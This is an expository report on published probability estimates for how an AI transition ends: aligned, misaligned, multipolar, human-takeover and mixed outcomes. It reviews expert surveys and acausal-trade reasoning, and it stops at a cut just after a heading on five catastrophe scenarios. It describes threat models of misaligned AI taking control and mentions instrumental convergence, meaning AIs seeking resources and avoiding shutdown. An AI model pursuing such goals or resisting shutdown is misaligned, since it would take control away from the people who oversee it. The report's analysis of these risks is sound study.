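# Published probability splits among aligned, misaligned and mixed outcomes of AI transitions

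## The kinds of outcome and why a split among them matters

An AI transition is the period in which a civilization builds AI that exceeds its members in nearly every ability that matters for power, such as research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Humanity has not completed one. Since the 2010s, researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies have published probabilities for how Earth's transition will end. Some give only a probability of disaster. Others give an outcome split, which is a set of probabilities for several endings that add up to 100%. An invented example is 50% for AI that serves humanity, 30% for AI that takes control for its own ends, and 20% for everything in between.

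An AI is aligned if it pursues what its makers would want it to pursue, and misaligned if it pursues goals they would not endorse. Suppose a health ministry builds a very capable AI to run its hospitals. The AI is aligned if it goes on improving treatment in the way the ministry hoped, even once nobody can check its work. If training has instead left it with the goal of raising recorded recovery rates, and it turns away the patients least likely to recover, it is misaligned, even though it has not malfunctioned and has no malice. The makers may be all of humanity acting together, a company's board, or one ruler, and an AI aligned with the ruler can be a catastrophe for everybody else.

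"Alignment" also has looser uses. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three uses in the research literature. Many engineers mean task reliability, so a chatbot that invents facts counts as somewhat misaligned. Others judge a system by its effects on society. A recommender that maximizes clicks as its designers wished may still count as misaligned if it polarizes its users. The oldest use of the phrase "AI alignment" concerns takeover, and researchers who use it this way study the goals of future systems far more capable than today's. These aims can conflict. Cutting a model's factual errors makes it more reliable, but a researcher who fears takeover may object that it also makes a possibly misaligned system more competent. Forecasts about the AI transition concern alignment in the takeover sense, about which a well-behaved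 chatbot is only indirect evidence.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on the scale of probability. Someone whose credence in a claim is 20% finds it as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn that holds 20 red balls and 80 white ones. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened, and much of the confusion about AI forecasts comes from leaving the condition out. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out a tree with four such steps. Let p1 be the probability that "transformative AI", able to do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within some set period. Then p2 is the probability that it takes over the main decisions, given that it arrives; p3 the probability that it is misaligned, given that it takes over; and p4 the probability that an AI with good goals at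 the start cannot correct them when they later turn out to be wrong. Doom can come through misalignment at the outset or through later failure:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

With all four probabilities at one half, the result is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. But this imaginary person also sees a 50% chance that the AI doesn't arrive in the period. If it does arrive, the probability of doom is 37.5%. Both figures express the same beliefs, but only the conditional one is about how an AI transition ends.

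P(doom) is an informal term for the probability a person assigns to a catastrophic outcome from AI. Its meaning varies between speakers and can vary within one paper. Growiec and Prettner note that it typically refers to human extinction within this century, but their own formula also covers a future in which people survive but have permanently lost power.

Even when people agree on what p(doom) means, the figure doesn't show how they divide the remaining probability among other outcomes. Growiec and Prettner's scenario with even odds throughout gives a p(doom) of about 20%, with 50% on the AI never arriving, 25% on AI that arrives but never takes over, and 6% on a benevolent AI in charge. Another of their scenarios has the AI certain to arrive, a 30% chance of takeover, a 30% chance of misalignment given takeover, and even odds that an AI aligned at takeover later fails. That also gives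 a p(doom) of about 20%, but with 70% on AI without takeover and about 10% on a benevolent AI in charge. Two people with these views would report nearly the same p(doom) while disagreeing about how likely the other outcomes are. Growiec and Prettner chose the inputs as illustrations, and knew of nobody who had asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

### Control, values and the number of powers

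The categories "aligned singleton", "AI takeover", "multipolar" and "partially aligned" can overlap because they concern three separate questions: who holds control, whose values the outcome serves, and how many independent powers there are. If ten misaligned AIs divided the solar system among themselves, the outcome would be both an AI takeover and multipolar. A forecaster using this list would have to count that outcome twice or choose one category arbitrarily.

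The number of powers in control is the easiest feature of an outcome to separate from the others. A singleton is a single agent or organization with lasting control over a whole civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) requires that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can effectively control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine would qualify. A singleton may be good, bad or neutral, and it may contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own ends. Bostrom also counts a world with no one at the top, in which all advanced cultures converge on the same values. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but that forecast does not cover what its values would be. In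 a multipolar outcome, several independent powers, human or AI, keep control over parts of the future.

Humans could lose control of an AI whether or not its values are aligned with theirs. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, therefore classifies outcomes by both control and alignment. It ranks losing control of a misaligned superintelligence as the worst outcome and losing control of an aligned one as the mildest failure, because the aligned AI would still act on human goals. Growiec and Prettner make takeover a condition of their best scenario, "cornucopia", on the ground that slow human decisions would hold back growth. Most other writers use "AI takeover" more narrowly, to mean an outcome in which misaligned AI systems hold lasting control, whether or not people survive. Their probabilities of takeover therefore correspond most closely to p2 × p3 in the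 formula above, not to p2 alone. A human takeover is an outcome in which a few people use AI that obeys them to gain lasting control.

With the questions apart, the awkward cases find a place.

| Outcome | Who holds control? | Whose values does it serve? | How many powers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI aligned with all of humanity, without a rival | Humanity through the AI, or the AI itself | Humanity's | One |
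| Misaligned AI that wipes people out | AI | The AI's own | One or several |
| AI that rules but leaves people alive and comfortable | AI | The AI's own; people do well at little cost to it | One or several |
| AI that cares slightly about people | AI | Mostly the AI's own, a little of humanity's | One or several |
| A dictator with obedient AI | One person | The dictator's | One |
| Many aligned AIs whose owners compete ruinously | Many owners | Each owner's in intention, nobody's in full | Several |

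An AI that rules over comfortable people has taken over by the test of control, but many people would still hesitate to call that doom. The case is plausible because keeping people alive would take extremely little from a ruling AI, as Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out, and would probably slow its industrial expansion only slightly. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines the AI's incentives. It starts with a world in which people can still impose credible sanctions on a misaligned superintelligence, then weakens their position step by step: an AI too strong to punish that must compete with rivals for what people produce, an AI with no rivals, and finally an AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future. It argues that misalignment and a vast gap in strength do not by themselves guarantee catastrophe. A split that counts takeover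 and extinction as one outcome does not show how much probability falls on takeovers that people survive.

An AI that cares slightly about people is harder to classify, because "slight" care can mean two different things. The AI might be willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people, which would be generous by any earthly standard, since a billionth of the stars in the Milky Way is at least a hundred. Or it might only weakly prefer that humans survive, and so might let everyone die if it found a better use for the Earth's matter. Both cases are AI takeovers, and even in the generous one almost everything goes to the AI's own goals. The difference is immense for the people involved, but it barely changes how most of the resources are used.

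*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which misaligned AI may disempower humanity, while fully aligned AI will work for bad outcomes if the people it answers to have malicious or thoughtless goals, and would give them more power than any present technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise list stable global totalitarianism as a challenge separate from AI takeover. A survey that offers only "aligned" and "misaligned" as answers leaves each respondent to decide whether an AI that does exactly what a dictator wants counts as aligned, since it is aligned with the dictator but not with humanity.

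Competition can be ruinous even if no AI is misaligned. Bostrom suggests that a world with many top-level powers may be unable to solve problems such as arms races, or a race to colonize space that burns up the resources everyone wanted. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a nearer version, in which states that fear a rival's lead may hand nuclear decisions to machines. Both sides may also enter a war expecting to win, because AI capabilities can't be counted the way missiles can. They consider loss of control to AI a further danger, but the danger of war doesn't depend on it. A war that destroyed civilization would leave nobody in control, so it falls outside the table, although many people would include it in their p(doom).

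### What "partially aligned" can mean

In a partially aligned outcome, the makers' values shape only part of the future. At least three situations fit this description, and they have little in common.

One is a single AI that has some of its makers' goals and some others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that superhuman AI will very probably destroy humanity, gave a reason to doubt that such an AI would deliver a proportionate share of what people want. In a comment on an essay by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, he imagined an AI whose training leaves it with thousands of small desires. Nine-tenths of them are easy to satisfy, but the rest require using up all the nearby galaxies, and the best attainable combination doesn't include people living happily anywhere. Barak replied that a thousand such strong goals are much the same as one. He also saw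 no good reason to expect goals of that strength, since people have learned to preserve species and habitats, and an AI unsure of the future would have reason to be similarly cautious. They disagree over whether an AI with mixed goals would leave room for people or use everything for its most demanding goals, in which case the outcome would not be partially aligned even though the AI was.

The phrase can also mean AI loyal to a few people. Such an AI is fully aligned with its owners, but aligned with humanity only to the extent that the owners happen to want what others want. Used this way, the phrase is a milder name for human takeover, and how harmful the takeover is depends on the owners' characters.

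Lastly, some AIs in a world may be aligned while others are not. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid catastrophe without exceptional competence, considers such a world when AI is at roughly human level. People with aligned AIs must then stop the misaligned ones and keep their own systems aligned as these grow more capable than their makers. Described this way, partial alignment is a stage that may end with either side in full control. It lasts only if the two sides divide control of the future between them, in which case the outcome is also multipolar.

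A forecaster who puts 20% on "partially aligned" could mean that a civilization's resources will be controlled by one ruler with a mix of values, by a small group that follows its own wishes, or by several parties with different values who have either divided the resources or are still competing for them.

### Two ways of sorting the outcomes

*Five Worlds of AI* (Aaronson and Barak, 2023), the essay that drew Yudkowsky's comment, models its list on a famous set of five possible worlds in complexity theory. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls fairly soon and AI, like nuclear power, fails to fulfill most of its early promise. In Futurama, AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, remains a tool that people use, and on balance does a great deal of good. AI-Dystopia makes similar technical assumptions but has a far worse result: mass surveillance, job losses that enrich a tiny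 elite, and the end of people's ability to resist oppression by refusing orders. In Singularia, AIs improve themselves without needing human data or hardware, pursue their own goals, and treat people as benevolent gods would. In Paperclipalypse, equally powerful AIs are hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out. The name comes from the stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

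The five worlds cover the three questions unevenly. AI-Fizzle contains no AI transition. Futurama and AI-Dystopia largely stop short of one and differ in whom the technology serves, though Aaronson and Barak remark that some people might call a given future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. Only Singularia and Paperclipalypse clearly follow a completed transition. AI is in control in both, with the best treatment of people in Singularia and the worst in Paperclipalypse. The list has no world where a misaligned AI rules but lets people live, or where a dictator has an obedient AI that surpasses everyone. Aaronson and Barak meant to describe extremes, allowed for mixtures, and assigned no probabilities. A forecaster who assigned them would need a sixth category for outcomes outside the five worlds, and that category might receive the highest probability.

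The split also depends on whose values count. Isaac Grosof, a reader, objected that the line between Singularia and Paperclipalypse should not depend on how humans fare. Grosof considers a future full of joyful and interesting lives good whether or not those living them are human. Someone who agrees and someone who cares only about humans could expect exactly the same events and report different splits.

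The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sorted outcomes differently, also in 2023. He separates dying from having a bad future, since people may survive but irreversibly spoil their future. He also separates AI takeover from other bad futures, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments that nobody can undo, and a society that drives itself mad during very rapid change. He defines takeover as a world governed by AI systems in which people failed to build AI that shares their values or cares a lot about helping them. Takeover need not kill anyone, and he allows that the resulting future may not be objectively terrible.

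Christiano's categories cover cases that Aaronson and Barak's five worlds leave out, but his categories overlap. Most people might die in a takeover, survive one, or die in a war in which no AI takes over, so his probabilities of mass death and takeover cannot be treated as separate parts of 100%. Turning them into an outcome split requires separating the overlapping cases first. The five worlds hardly overlap but leave large gaps, and published numbers have one problem or the other, depending on the categories they use.

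### Acausal trade and the misaligned share

Research on acausal trade requires knowing what kind of outcome is typical across civilizations, not only on Earth. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot interact, each acting on what it infers about the other. The entry *acausal trade* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, gives a toy case in which one agent mainly wants time and the other mainly wants space. Either may find itself in surroundings rich in the resource that only the other can use well. If each would work for the other's goal in that situation, both do better on average than if each had pursued only its own. They cannot enforce a contract, but each is deterred from cheating because the other could predict it. Neither can confirm that the other exists, so each scales its favors to the probability that a partner with the relevant goals exists.

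Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to benefit distant agents' values because one's own choice is evidence that similar agents choose likewise. It relies on similarity between agents rather than prediction. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduced the idea under an earlier name and begins with a game. Twenty people who reason alike each choose in private between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for themselves. Each player does better by taking, whatever the others do, but everyone gets $5 if all take and $38 if all give. A player who regards her own choice as a sign of what the other nineteen will do therefore has a reason to give. Oesterheld argues that agents scattered across a very large universe are in the same position if they care about what happens in distant places and can sometimes help another value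 system while giving up little. Causal decision theory, which has many defenders, rejects this reasoning because it recommends acts for their effects alone. The proposal remains a minority interest. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk, which carried out some of the research, states in its *Overview* of ECL work that the topic is not among its current priorities.

Both ideas depend in practice on what the potential partners want. The partners' values descend from those of evolved creatures if most civilizations keep control of their AI, but if most lose control, the partners are largely machines whose goals came out of failed training. The relevant quantity is the misaligned share, the fraction of civilizations past their AI transition that misaligned AI controls. Oesterheld allowed that most of the other cooperators could be artificial intelligences and emulated brains, with human-like agents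 a small minority. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden (2023) sorts distant agents into humans, evolved aliens and misaligned AIs. He weights a set of values by the number of agents who hold it, adjusted for their power, times the average correlation between their choices and one's own. Under this rule, a value with ten times as many holders who correlate half as strongly counts five times as much.

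The misaligned share determines how many civilizations hold the AIs' values. Suppose every civilization has equal power and correlations stay fixed. If the misaligned share rises from 10% to 90%, the number of AI-controlled civilizations rises from one for every nine others to nine for every other one, and the relative weight of the AIs' values grows by a factor of 81. The correlation between human choices and the AIs' choices may matter just as much. Finnveden thinks human choices are less likely to be evidence about the choices of misaligned AIs than about those of evolved aliens. If that correlation were zero, ECL would give no reason to benefit the AIs' values, however many AIs there were. The AIs could still be partners in acausal trade, which does not require similarity.

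The usual p(doom) is a poor estimate of the misaligned share. It often includes wars that leave no one alive to trade with, and sometimes human takeovers, in which the values that survive are those of a few humans. It may also exclude outcomes in which a misaligned AI treats people well, though such an AI is as much a potential trading partner as one that kills them. The number of powers matters too, since a multipolar civilization may hold several sets of values at once. A singleton on Earth would not rule out others elsewhere. Bostrom observes that many could exist in the universe, provided they are too far apart to affect one another.

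This report covers the outcome splits people have published, what each of them meant by the categories, and whether a split for Earth tells us anything about other civilizations. The last of these depends on the kind of uncertainty behind the split. A credence of 30% in AI takeover may come from shared uncertainty, about a fact that is the same for every civilization, such as how hard alignment is. It may also come from local uncertainty, about facts that differ between civilizations, such as their politics or luck. Two people can both give 30% for Earth, one because alignment may be too hard for every civilization and the other because only some civilizations will be careless. They should then expect very different outcomes in the rest of the universe.

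## Surveys on how good or bad the outcome will be

Surveys about the long-run effects of AI mostly ask how good or bad those effects will be for people. Few ask who will hold control or how many powers will share it. The results are either probabilities split across good and bad outcomes or single probabilities of disaster, so estimating the odds of an AI takeover from them requires further assumptions.

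*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Respondents saw about a one in three chance that very advanced machine intelligence would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This figure includes futures only somewhat worse than having no such machines, so it isn't a p(doom) of 33%.

AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the last two surveys. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round should be out soon. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as the benchmark for expert opinion and compared them with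 the answers of AI systems.

### The five-way question

The 2023 round ran from October 5 to 24. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues and offered them $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Of the people contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded. The 2022 round had 738 respondents from two of the same venues.

For the central question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The scale ran from "extremely good", such as a rapid rise in how well people live, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction, with three milder grades in between: good overall, roughly neutral and bad overall. The answers are therefore probabilities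 conditional on something close to a completed AI transition, and few other surveys impose such a condition so clearly.

In 2023 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%, and 38% of them put it at 10% or more. The median for an extremely good outcome was 10%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good one.

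Grace and colleagues also give a complete set of medians from a 2019 survey that asked for the same five probabilities. In that survey, by Zhang and colleagues, 524 researchers who had published at two major conferences took part:

| Long-run impact | Median probability, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| Good on balance | 27% |
| Roughly neutral | 16% |
| Bad on balance | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 2% |

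These medians add up to 75%, although each respondent's answers should have added up to 100%. This can happen with medians. For example, if three people each put all their probability on a different outcome (good, neutral or bad), the median for every outcome is 0%, while the mean for each is 33%. Means always add up to 100% if each person's answers do, so only the means form an outcome split. However, a few people with extreme views can move a mean a long way.

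In the three AI Impacts surveys, the median probability given to extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% each time. The mean for extremely bad outcomes, however, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents giving them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, since respondents from the two original venues held very similar opinions to the full sample. Over the same fourteen months, the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047.

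### Three ways to ask about extinction

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three randomly assigned questions about catastrophe. One group of 1,321 people gave the probability that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second group of 661 gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems will cause the same result. The remaining 655 answered the first question for the next 100 years only.

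The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, and the shares of respondents who gave at least 10% were 47%, 51% and 41%. If the questions are read literally, the second event cannot be more probable than the first, because losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction. Each respondent saw only one wording, so the inconsistency is between the two groups of respondents. It is smaller than the medians suggest. People tend to answer in round numbers, and a difference of four percentage points in the share who said 10% or more was enough to double the median.

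The first two answers may be nearly equal because researchers think loss of control accounts for almost all extinction-level risk. In that case, the second question gives the survey's best estimate of the probability of AI takeover. But the answers are equally consistent with respondents reacting to the words "human extinction" and paying little attention to the stated cause. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody answered both questions.

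A second, larger discrepancy is that the mean answer to the first extinction question was 16.2%, while the mean for "extremely bad" in the five-way question was 9%. One would expect the five-way figure to be higher, because that question was conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing, which the extinction question was not, and its worst category could also include disasters other than extinction and disempowerment. Grace and colleagues emphasize that the medians are close, and take this as a sign that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined were of the kind covered by the extinction question. The gap in the means may come from the format, since respondents had to divide 100% among five options in one question but considered extinction alone in the other. If so, a p(doom) from a single question will tend to be higher than the probability given to the worst category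 of a split, even when the same people answer both.

Opinions vary widely however the question is worded. Kauk calculated that the middle 90% of answers to the first extinction question ran from 0% to 70%. In November 2026 he put the question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He also had the models choose the most likely cause. They chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, and malicious use in almost none. Kauk does not treat these results as independent evidence, because the models have probably learned from published expert polls, including the one he compared them with.

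### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

When AI Impacts published its 2023 survey results in January 2024, many headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from people in the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many reflected the perspective of people who already expect doom, and he especially objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

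Dietterich's second complaint matters to a reader who wants the overall chance of disaster, but the assumption is useful for an outcome split, which concerns only how an AI transition ends. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer because, without a stated mechanism, "extremely bad" may cover a misaligned AI that kills everyone, a war between states with obedient AIs, or a plague that terrorists made with AI's help.

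Other critics questioned the sample. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people would ignore the invitation, as she had, and leave the survey to junior researchers and those keen to have their voices heard. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of people who did and did not respond. As Mitchell suspected, senior researchers were underrepresented, with those who had at least 1,000 citations responding at only 69% of the base rate. But seniority made little difference to the probability people gave for extremely bad outcomes. As for those keen to be heard, only 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought more about the risks did give higher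 probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the risks may raise people's estimates, or people who are already worried may think about them more.

Critics also objected that AI Impacts has received money from organizations close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and counts AI risk among its priorities. Grace replied that she had written at length on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assume. Although the funding cannot have changed the answers respondents gave, it may have influenced which questions they were asked.

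Surveys that ask for opinions in words give a calmer impression than those that ask for percentages, but the results are largely compatible. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, of whom 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic. A professor who gives 70% to good outcomes and 5% to extinction could still answer "somewhat optimistic". In a 2022 poll of 327 computational linguistics researchers, 36% agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, though "plausibly" does not correspond to any particular probability.

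*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which the team thinks is the largest such sample so far. The survey included the open question "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, the team concludes from the answers that the existential threat is not what troubles most researchers. The open question addresses Dietterich's worry about leading questions, but it doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher who thinks extinction is 5% likely may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

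Knowledge of the arguments also varies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a central argument for expecting AI takeover, which holds that AIs with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off.

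Researchers may have become more worried since 2023. That year, 35% of those surveyed said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ, and a preference about speed is not an estimate of the probability of disaster.

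### The 2026 summit survey

People who work on these risks for a living give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

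The question did not mention AI, so the figures include nuclear war and pandemics. One respondent thought outright extinction was fairly hard to cause and put most of the probability on indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization.

Attendees had more trouble with the term "disempowerment". One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A second took the word to mean that humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive, excluding cases where people deliberately hand over to successors who share many of their values. A third put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said need not make the future bad. A fourth saw giving up control as the danger itself,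 because it would probably go badly whatever alignment methods people used.

A world that a faithful, aligned AI governs permanently could therefore count toward the 25% for some respondents but not others. The first two attendees would count it as a success, but under a literal reading it is permanent disempowerment, because humans no longer decide. The figure combines misaligned AI outcomes with an unknown share of aligned ones, so it can't be used as a probability of AI takeover unless we know how many people read the question each way.

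The survey also asked whether the field should devote more or fewer resources to various problems. The clearest result was that 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more work on human takeover. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average was +0.78 for human takeover and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. Attendees were judging what extra resources would achieve, and misaligned AI already gets much of the field's attention, so these averages don't show that they think human takeover is more likely. Those who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected this later leaned toward less.

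In the discussion after publication, one critic objected that the organizers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, given them widely read memos promoting work on human takeover, and then presented the results as the view of leaders in AI safety. He guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. The organizers conceded that the group leaned toward one school of thought, but doubted that the memos had influenced the answers much, because attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent and many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any. A second critic named several schools, among them campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers, and thought diversity should be judged by whether each school's sharpest critics of the consensus had attended. An attendee replied that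 about half of the schools on that list were decently represented.

Selection affects surveys of other groups too, because people who attend an event on AI risk or volunteer to forecast AI are disproportionately likely to think the subject urgent already. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard University a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' first extinction question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of the participants in a forecasting survey gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a probability of more than 10%. Many of them were junior AI professionals who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040.

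### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods, surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) and members of the public, with new questions in each wave. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

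Forecasters in this wave estimated the chance that AI directly causes a global catastrophe, defined as the death within five years of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. They gave estimates for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

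| AI-caused catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid column is close to a forecast conditional on an AI transition, since its scenario describes one that is complete or nearly so by 2030. The slow column's 2% covers both worlds that never have a transition and worlds that have a late one, because AI that is only an assistant in 2030 could still surpass people in 2045. The gap between 2% and 10% is therefore the effect of fast progress this decade rather than of an AI transition as such. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that speed leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would trigger protective measures before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity.

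Combining the columns into one overall probability gives at best a rough indication of its size. *Introducing LEAP*, an announcement of the panel's first results, gives 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one. If these figures are used as weights and the remaining 49% is assigned to a middle scenario with a risk between 2% and 10%, the total by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. But the first wave asked forecasters what share of panelists would later judge that each scenario best matched reality, so the figures are not probabilities of the scenarios. The Institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out. Medians from different questions also need not combine in this way.

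In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The Institute also calculated the share of each person's estimated catastrophic risk that came from AI. The median expert's share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Estimates were much higher for less severe events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, while the superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The most commonly expected events were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires an AI takeover.

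The wave also asked about democracy. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. With rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two more would become authoritarian, for a total of four or more, and a 5% chance that the total would be five or more. Those who expected higher totals argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. These figures are not probabilities of human takeover, because an authoritarian government may later fall and may owe little of its power to AI. They do suggest that experts see a substantial political danger that the catastrophe question does not capture, since a country can lose its democracy with hardly any deaths.

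The forecasting website Metaculus uses a stricter threshold, human extinction or near-extinction. According to Growiec and Prettner, its users' mean probability of this happening by 2100 was 5% as of March 2026, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 well below 1%. The next wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was to focus on the benefits of AI.

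### What the questions cover

Only the surveys with a five-way question report probabilities for both good and bad outcomes, and none of the questions measures the probability of takeover by misaligned AI on its own.

| Question | Good outcomes? | What counts as the bad outcome? | Misaligned AI apart from human misuse? | Takeover that people survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, five-way question | Yes | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | No | Each respondent decides |
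| Grace and colleagues, AI advances | No | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No | Included if disempowerment is permanent and severe |
| Grace and colleagues, inability to control AI | No | The same | Partly, by naming the cause | The same |
| Summit survey, 2026 | No | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | No | Included, but readings differ |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI catastrophe | No | Deaths of over 10% of people | No | Only if over 10% die |
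| Forecasting Research Institute, democracy | No | More authoritarian states | Concerns human rule only | Not covered |
| Metaculus | No | Extinction or near-extinction | No | Not covered |

AI Impacts separated misaligned AI from human misuse in one part of its 2023 survey, but it asked how much concern each scenario deserved, not how likely it was. When the eleven scenarios were ranked by "extreme" concern, authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations came third, and a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were not set right came seventh. AIs with wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing the role of humans in decisions, which is closer to a takeover without mass death, came tenth. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may deserve concern because it is likely, terrible, or both, so the ranking cannot be converted into probabilities.

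Death tolls are an especially poor guide to the misaligned share. One forecaster might give AI takeover a 20% chance this century, think that half of all takeovers would kill more than a tenth of humanity, and see a separate 3% chance that people using AI as a weapon would kill that many. This forecaster would answer 13% to the panel's catastrophe question. A second forecaster who gives takeover only a 5% chance, thinks it would always be that deadly, and puts misuse at 8% would also answer 13%, even though the first thinks misaligned AI is four times as likely to end up in control.

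## Surveys on which kind of catastrophe and how many powers

Telling those two forecasters apart requires asking what kind of catastrophe each expects. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett put this question to 135 researchers, most of them at organizations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. They published a summary in 2021. Respondents were told to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They then gave a probability to each of five scenarios and to "other scenarios". Because the answers are conditional on a catastrophe, they don't measure how likely respondents thought one was.

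### The five scenarios

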